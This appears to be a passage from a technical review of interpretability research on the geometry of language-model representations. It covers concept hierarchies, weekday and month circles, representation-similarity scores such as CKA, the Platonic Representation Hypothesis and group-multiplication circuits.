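Critics then tested the method on cases where these shapes should have no meaning. Made-up categories of unrelated words also appeared to form simplices and right angles, and animal categories still formed them when the critics replaced Gemma's trained unembeddings with random ones.

Three points form a triangle unless they all lie on one line. Similarly, a handful of random points in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions will practically always form a simplex, so we learn almost nothing about a category by finding one.

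Right angles are also common in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.022 for Gemma. Whitening pushes the token vectors further apart. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make them all almost exactly perpendicular.

In that case, even an absurd hierarchy would pass the test. Let the parent category contain "teapot", "gravel", "opera" and "Tuesday", and let the child contain only "teapot" and "gravel". If the four token vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the averages are

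parent = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and child = (½, ½, 0, 0).

The difference between the child and the parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the parent. This happens because the child's words are among the parent's, regardless of what the words mean. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far too many for all of them to be perpendicular to one another, but the argument still holds approximately.

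The critics also thought that "joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that the critics' plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. So the method doesn't make every pair of vectors perpendicular, but it didn't give joy and sadness opposite directions either.

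### Park's baselines

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and a revised version of the paper added two. One replaces each concept's true parent with a random concept. The cosine between the random parent's vector *p* and the difference *c* − *p*, where *c* is the original concept's vector, was then far from zero. We should expect this even if all the concept vectors are perpendicular, because the cosine is −0.71 when *c* and *p* are perpendicular and equally long. The tendency of random vectors to be perpendicular therefore can't explain the right angles by itself.

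The other baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the words but keeps the categories, so a child concept's words are still a subset of its parent's. The right angles still appeared, as they do for the teapots and gravel. So the right angles found using all of a concept's words were not evidence that the model represents the meaning of the hierarchy.

To remove the overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% sample of words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The real unembeddings still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. If token vectors are perpendicular and a parent has three times as many words as its child, the expected cosine is about −0.19. The critics' argument therefore roughly predicts the result for the shuffled unembeddings, but not for the real ones.

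This reply deals with the objection that the right angles come only from overlapping word lists, but it supports only a fairly modest result. If concept vectors are close to averages of their words, as Park and colleagues say theirs are, a parent's vector is roughly a weighted average of its children's. The differences between the children and the parent then cancel out, so their dot products with the parent must average about zero. Random sampling disturbs this only if the words have little in common. The test therefore mostly confirms that words in a category share a direction, which was already clear from the held-out words. A cosine close to zero for each child, not just on average, would be better evidence for the theorem.

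### A hierarchy from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation for the geometry that remains. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. The researchers measure this with

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other and P_i is the frequency of word *i*. M is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would produce. The average value falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet.

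Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec effectively learn the leading eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns that account for most of its structure. Suppose M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant and an animal. These are the eigenvectors for four words:

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
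| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The broad division comes before the finer ones because it has a larger eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart prove that the main divisions come in this order for any complete binary tree in which M is positive and falls with distance. Their proof uses the fact that swapping the two branches below any node leaves M unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be sorted into those with matching values on the two branches and those with opposite signs.

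For 15-word trees from WordNet, the leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in Gemma's unembeddings. This held with and without whitening, so the result depends less on the coordinates than the right angles do.

The same model, built only from the fitted decay of M, also produced nearly right angles between parents and differences, though they were not exact even without noise. A language model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for handling hierarchies to produce the geometry that Park and colleagues found. The hierarchy is still present in the vectors, but the words' statistics can account for it, and its presence doesn't show whether the language model uses it.

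Both studies look only at single tokens in the unembedding layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes relations such as the one between Babe Ruth and "baseball player". It also distinguishes finding and steering a concept's parent from passing a stronger causal test of whether an edit fits with the rest of the hierarchy.

### Lobes among SAE latents

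The directions in a dictionary can also form shapes. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE latents that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and recorded which latents were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. They grouped the latents by how often they were active together, without using their directions.

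With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers. The groups also occupied different regions of the space of directions, and the researchers called them "lobes", after those of the brain.

They tested the link between activity and direction in two ways. First, they grouped the latents again using only their directions, and compared how well this grouping and randomly permuted labels agreed with the original grouping. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and compared its accuracy on real and random directions. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above the random baselines, respectively.

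Given these numbers, latents with related activity clearly tend to have related directions. But with thousands of latents, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance, so the numbers don't measure how strong the relationship is. They also don't show that there are gaps between the lobes. The code and mathematics lobe is the most believable of the groups because it appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence that the researchers tried.

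Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, in which the step from Austria to Vienna is the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern. Their first search among the SAE directions found mostly noise. They looked at activation vectors from early layers and found that the largest principal component at layer 0 tracked word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland". The two steps therefore differ considerably along that direction, even if the model represents the relation between country and capital the same way for both pairs.

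Removing word length and other distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) produced much better parallelograms, though not every removed direction had a clear interpretation. Some improvement is guaranteed, because LDA uses labels for which pairs share a relation and chooses directions in which those pairs are similar. Running LDA with shuffled labels, or testing the chosen directions on new pairs, would show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

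### Seven days in a circle

Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. This can mean that the seven points lie roughly on a circle, that positions between the points also stand for something, or that the model uses the circle to calculate, for example, which day comes three days after Friday. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others.

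The arrangement of the days in calendar order is well supported. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, averaged the activation vectors for each day of the week and looked for the shortest closed route through the seven averages. In every case they fitted, the route followed the calendar. Seven points have 360 possible circular orders if we ignore direction, so a random arrangement would rarely match the calendar. They measured the distances in the full activation space, so the order isn't an effect of projecting the points onto two principal components.

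### Circles from correlated words

A model could have this circle even if its task doesn't require it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of which words appear in passages from Wikipedia and then reconstruct the lists. The network had to represent 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions. Its directions for the twelve months formed a circle, although its only task was to reconstruct the lists.

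January appears more often with December and February than with August, and applying PCA directly to the data gives a circle too. When a network has few dimensions, it can save space by giving correlated words overlapping directions. "December" then helps the network reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words often occur in the same passages. This differs from the usual account of superposition, in which any overlap between features is harmful interference.

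Whether a circle appears also depends on how much space the network has. In a simulation with twelve features and circular correlations, Prieto and colleagues varied only the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the features |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | All at right angles |

The data had the same circular structure throughout, so the features could still be related even if they didn't form a circle. On the Wikipedia data, the months also became closer to perpendicular as the network grew, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer.

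Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, whatever the months are. We can see the effect with four seasons, using the numbers from the example with plants and animals. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. After the pattern that all the seasons share, the two strongest are

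(1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1),

both with an eigenvalue of 0.8. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), equally spaced around a circle. The plants and animals form a tree because each word has one close relative, while each season has two.

With more points, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two principal components show a circle. The faster waves add ripples in other dimensions. The predictions matched word embeddings and the internal vectors of a large language model.

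The circle, plotted without "May", also remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" still appears more with "December" than with "August", and the network can learn the order of the months from such words. In a further test, a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the numbers from one to seventeen were not.

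Together, these studies convincingly explain why months form a circle. The detailed tests concern months rather than weekdays, but the same explanation probably applies to weekdays, since neighbouring days appear together in texts for similar reasons.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the seven points for the days of the week also passes through the gaps between them, so a position halfway from Monday to Tuesday could be read as Monday night. Two earlier findings seemed to support this reading. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's vector towards the previous day, while phrases for later times of day shift it towards the next. Wurgaft and colleagues found that moving a vector steadily around the circle changes a model's predictions smoothly.

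Gupta and colleagues tested these interpretations on Llama-3.1-8B, with further checks on two other models. They fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages at layer 2 and moved the model's activation vector along it in equal steps. Each step changed the model's output very little near a day and a lot between days. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the vector at layer 28. This sensitivity had a minimum at each day, and the minima extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

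Earlier research had found that the vectors a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. This suggests that the model rarely produces vectors in the gaps between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues had moved the vector at a late layer, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes. Little computation remains after that layer to turn a gradual shift into a jump.

One weakness of the sensitivity evidence is that the sevenfold pattern could come from the seven separate day names in the model's vocabulary. When the researchers removed the scores for those words from the output, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear. They also caution that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity arise, so a sensitivity minimum isn't proof of a discrete state.

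More direct tests used sentences that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The times shifted the vectors in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the circle represented time continuously, the hours of a day would have to fill most of that gap. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

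The model did represent and use the time, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. In one experiment, it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the part of the early–late direction that lies outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier one way and 1.1 hours later the other.

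Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues varied how likely each day was in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the vectors moved straight from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, and mostly stayed out of the gap between the two days. When the average vector for such a sentence fell in that gap, it could be because the average combined two groups of vectors, each near a different day.

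They also looked at tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages. The vectors for each day were widely scattered, and many fell between days. The researchers then substituted the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions' vectors from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. The vectors had mostly fallen between days because an excerpt's context shifted the vectors for all seven days together.

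This correction is also a choice of coordinates, since it removes everything the seven versions share. It suits a question about differences between days, and the other tests support the same conclusion without it. The weekday circle is therefore best described as seven states in a circular order. This may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, which the researchers leave for future work.

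### Does the model compute with the circle?

Replacing a model's vector for Monday with its vector for Tuesday can change what the model does, but this would work even if the seven day vectors were scattered at random. Showing that the circle matters requires a test that depends on its shape. For example, if the same rotation by a seventh of a turn moved every day's answer forward by one day, that would be good evidence that the model uses the circular arrangement.

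Some small networks clearly use such shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and another to give the direction from one US city to another. The inputs had no correlations that could produce a circle or a map, but the first network still represented the sines and cosines needed for the addition, and the second represented the coordinates of the cities. The researchers then removed either the directions representing these values or everything else.

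| Task | Full network | Only these directions | Without these directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |
| Directions between cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |

In these networks, the shape exists because the calculation requires it. The circle of months in the compression network looked the same but had a different origin, so we can't tell a shape's origin from a plot alone.

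The evidence on weekdays is less clear for large language models. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that models use wave-like representations for addition, while Gupta and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without calculating with that circle. Both may be right. According to the study's title, Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts", so it could use waves to add ordinary numbers and then convert the result into a day, without using the weekday circle.

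## Do different networks arrive at the same representation?

The months form a circle in simple word embeddings and also inside large language models, which learn from text in a different way. Some researchers expect this kind of agreement to become widespread as models improve. Testing this requires a score for how similar two networks' activation vectors are, but the usual scores can make unrelated vectors look alike and networks with the same features look different.

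### How to compare two networks

Neuron 5 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, and the two networks may have different numbers of neurons. Researchers therefore run the same *n* inputs through both networks and compare how each network arranges them.

Let the rows of X be the first network's activation vectors and the rows of Y the second's. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ then hold the dot product of every pair of inputs. Subtracting the row and column means from these tables gives K and L. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, is

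CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of entries in the same position, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities. It equals 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. Rotating a network's vectors or enlarging them all equally doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single axis does.

To compute nearest-neighbour overlap, we list the *k* other inputs closest to each input in each network, take the share of the list that both networks have in common, and average over the inputs. The result depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how far away they are.

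These scores can differ widely. Suppose each network has one neuron, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' values. On six inputs, the first network gives 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and the second gives 10, 11, 0, 1, 20 and 21. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 100%. CKA is only 0.25, because the pairs are in a different order.

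### Embeddings in a narrow cone

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that language models give almost any two words similar vectors, especially in later layers. The vectors seemed to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the cause by splitting the cosine between two vectors *u* and *v* into one term per coordinate:

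cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model, the average cosine was 0.981, and a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of it. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero.

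In the later layers of all four language models tested, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity and largely determined which words looked most alike. Yet setting these dimensions to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so cosine similarity mostly measured something that these two models hardly used.

Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made the cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer. The last layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, then did about as well as the middle ones.

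The cone existed in the original coordinates, but only a few axes produced it. Standardising is also a choice of coordinates, but the human ratings give a reason to prefer it for questions about meaning. The rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so someone studying punctuation might prefer the original coordinates.

### Layers that looked identical

CKA can also compare layers within one network. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used it to compare every pair of layers in image classifiers. In networks that were large relative to their training data, long runs of layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright block on a map of the scores.

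A second way of writing CKA helps explain the blocks:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ and μⱼ measure the variance along each principal component of the two layers, and the unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ record where the inputs fall along those components. If one component dominates both layers, CKA depends almost entirely on whether those two components match. Inside the blocks, the first component dominated, and removing it made the blocks nearly disappear.

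A few unusual inputs are enough to produce such a component. For example, suppose two layers have one neuron each, and on five inputs the first neuron outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 and the second outputs 3, 1, 4, 2, 100. The CKA of the two layers is 0.999, but without the last input it is exactly 0.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found something similar in the image classifiers, where a small group of images produced very large activations throughout a block. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three training runs they examined, and leaving out 1% was enough in one run.

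The same few images therefore gave the misleading impression that layers within a network were nearly identical and that the blocks of two networks were very different. The blocks looked different because each network reacted to a different background colour. The blocks were partly real, though, since the earlier study had found that some layers inside a block contributed so little that they could be deleted with little loss of accuracy.

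### Scores that rise with model size

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data, even if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. In their best-known test, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

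*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores would rise with network size even if the networks were unrelated. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, random vectors are almost all at right angles to one another, so two tables of their pairwise similarities look much the same, whatever the inputs are.

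Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA that results from pairing the inputs at random:

√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1).

Here p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of dimensions, which are low if a few components hold most of the variance. For pure noise in *d* dimensions, the chance score is about d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.20 for 256 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. Real activation vectors are less evenly spread than noise, so their chance scores are lower, but these scores can still rise as the model gets larger. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, whatever the width.

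The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score by chance alone. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues used a null model that destroys the link between images and captions:

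1. They compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, *s*.
2. They shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the maximum again.
3. They repeat the shuffle many times and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. They report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ.

Calibration can reverse a trend. If a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is 0.20. If a larger one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is only 0.14.

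Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to share neighbours but not the distances to them. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

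The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. Shi and colleagues point out that the layers with the largest number of effective dimensions tend to set the threshold, and these need not be the layers that produced the highest real score. A good match between two layers can then score lower because of chance similarity elsewhere in the network. In the LLaMA family, calibrating the maximum changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in CKA. The models may therefore still converge globally as well.

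### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

The comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap has another weakness, because the two scores differ in more than one way. CKA uses the distances between all the inputs, while neighbour overlap uses only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences by adding a global score that ignores distances.

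Their score uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Each network's tree has *n* − 1 links for *n* inputs, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both trees. After calibration, all 204 model pairs agreed more than expected by chance, and the agreement generally rose with model size, as it did for neighbours.

You and colleagues then made both scores sensitive to distance. They rescaled each network's distances to a common range and gave each shared link the weight

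exp(−|log a − log b| / t),

where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two networks. A smaller *t* is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained on average.

| Strictness | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
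| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower the scores. The rise with model size also weakened as *t* fell, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The global part of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two networks with the same nearest neighbours must share much of their trees. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other links still matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend by size. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the result for neighbours, which also explains why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs.

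### Looking at closer neighbours

Even "local" agreement depends on how many inputs there are. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may have little in common with the original image because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection instead, the overlap was stable.

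Suppose the input is a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The two neighbours don't match, even though both are reasonable.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the shorter distances being compared. I think this is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall is not inevitable.

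The captions matter too, since a short caption leaves out most of what is in an image. On ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models up to about 100 to 250 words, where it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a raw score partly reflects how sensitive a language model is to the details of a particular caption. Correcting for this changed the ranking of models on two data sets.

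Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off when they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks, but partly continued on older language benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. Both groups agree that vision and language models match each other much less closely than two models of the same kind do.

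The training objective may be part of the reason. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separate models of images and text can learn the same representation up to a rotation. This requires both kinds of data to depict the same world and the training pairs to connect the same states of that world. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next token. A text encoder with 109 million parameters and a different objective matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. If the objective is part of the reason, making language models larger is a slow way to bring them into agreement with vision models.

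### How superposition hides agreement

Scores can also understate how much networks have in common. Suppose three networks have two neurons each, and each neuron's activation rises with one feature and falls with another. Rare features can share a neuron like this without much interference. The table assumes that the features are independent and vary equally.

| Network | Neuron 1 (up / down) | Neuron 2 (up / down) | Features in common with A | CKA with A |
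|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cats / cars | maps / trees | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| B | cats / maps | cars / trees | 4 of 4 | 0.50 |
| C | cats / cars | maps / boats | 3 of 4 | 0.63 |

B has exactly the same features as A, but C gets a higher score because the way it packs features into neurons is more similar to A's.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result. If *z* lists the strengths of the features and the two networks compute Az and Bz, CKA is approximately the cosine between AᵀA and BᵀB, the matrices that describe how the feature directions overlap within each network. When both networks pack the same *n* features into *m* neurons at random, and *m* is much smaller than *n*, CKA is about m/n. Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 50 neurons each would therefore score only about 0.05, even though a suitable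 decoder could recover sparse features from either one.

Scores based on matching individual neurons have a similar problem. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate that a neuron mixing three features equally has a correlation of only 1/√3, or 0.58, with a neuron devoted to one of them. They also trained pairs of small networks on 64 known features, changing only the random seed. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features but arranged them differently, and comparing SAE latents instead of neurons brought the score much closer to 1. With only eight neurons, comparing latents lowered the score, perhaps because the two networks had kept different features.

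The results for full-sized networks are mixed. Longon and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. In a vision transformer, using SAE latents instead of neurons raised the matching score at both layers they tested. In ResNet50, it raised the score at a late layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. When they used linear regression to predict one network's latents from the other's, the scores were lower than for neurons in every case but one, possibly because errors from the two SAEs add up.

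Liu and colleagues compared two families of pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly, in part to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents, so some improvement was to be expected. Researchers must also choose an SAE's size and penalty, and nobody knows the true features of these networks. Therefore, higher agreement between latents is weaker evidence in these models than in the small networks with known features.

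Superposition could also explain the Platonic trend. Larger networks have more room, so they can pack their features less tightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could make the networks' raw activations more similar. Similarity scores could then increase with size even if larger networks shared no more features than smaller ones.

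## Can two decompositions of one network both be right?

Nobody knows the true features of a large model, so it is hard to tell whether two descriptions of it conflict. In a very small network, researchers can inspect every weight and try every input. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes group multiplication as a standard testbed for such work. Two teams studied the same kind of network on this task and disagreed about how the network works.

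### Shuffling three cards

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the six ways to rearrange three cards form a group called S₃, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network that learns S₃ takes two rearrangements as input and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same result as doing both.

Two of the six shuffles leave card 3 where it is. One does nothing, and the other swaps cards 1 and 2. They form a subgroup, because combining them never produces a shuffle outside the pair. If we follow each of them with the same shuffle, we get a coset, a pair of shuffles that send card 3 to the same position. There are three cosets, one for each position.

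A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. S₃ has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns 1 to every shuffle.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.
- The two-dimensional representation puts the cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can write as a 2 × 2 matrix.

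Any function that assigns a number to each shuffle is a sum of parts from these three representations. If a neuron's input depends only on where card 3 goes, that input is constant on each coset.

| | Card 3 goes to position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's input | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Trivial part | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-dimensional part | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each coset contains one even and one odd shuffle, so the signs cancel and there is no sign part. Every function that is constant on these cosets therefore splits into a trivial part and a two-dimensional part. If we subtract the average, the neuron's input is 2 on one coset and −1 on the other two. It is still constant on cosets, but it also belongs to a single irreducible representation, so both descriptions fit.

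### Two accounts of the same networks

Both teams worked mainly with S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and with networks that had one hidden layer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, described the networks in terms of representations. They proposed that for inputs *a* and *b*, a network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of a representation ρ.
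2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes *c*.

If *c* is correct, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. In the two-dimensional representation of S₃, for example, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by 120° or 240°.

In their main network, two of the seven irreducible representations of S₅ accounted for nearly all of the weights that read the inputs. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers removed the hidden activity corresponding to ρ(ab) in the larger representation, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.8 expected from random guessing.

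In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks on S₅ and found that the inputs to nearly all hidden neurons were concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup. Their proposed algorithm also works with three cards. Suppose the first shuffle sends card 3 to position *p*, and the second sends whatever is at position *q* to position 1. Card 3 ends up at position 1 only if *p* = *q*. A neuron can compute this by giving the three positions the values 2, 0 and −2 and subtracting *p*'s value from *q*'s, which gives zero if the positions match.

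ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Together, the two neurons are active whenever card 3 does not end up at position 1, and enough pairs like this rule out every wrong answer. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron respond to both positive and negative results, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell.

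They rejected the account based on representations. Apart from the simple sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. They also pointed out that S₅ has 156 subgroups but far fewer irreducible representations, so the two accounts can't be equivalent. In their view, the neurons seemed to use representations only because functions that are constant on cosets tend to concentrate on a few representations.

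### One description that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed how the accounts fit together. They define a ρ-set as a set of vectors that the matrices of ρ only rearrange, like the corners of the triangle. In the networks they could explain, the input that a neuron receives from a group element *g* has the form

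f(g) = a·ρ(g)b,

where *a* is a fixed vector and *b* belongs to a ρ-set. If *b* is corner 3 of the triangle, ρ(g)b is the corner where card 3 ends up. If *a* points towards corner 1, the function's values are in the ratio 2 : −1 : −1, as in the table.

A function can fit either of the earlier descriptions without fitting the other. If *b* is an arbitrary point in the plane, the six shuffles usually move it to six different places. In that case the function still belongs to the two-dimensional representation but is not constant on the cosets. The original values 5, 2 and 2 are constant on cosets but mix two representations. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have the form above, where some shuffle other than the identity leaves *b* in place.

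The combined description also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest ρ-set for the more often learned representation has five vectors, while the other's has ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first representation needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

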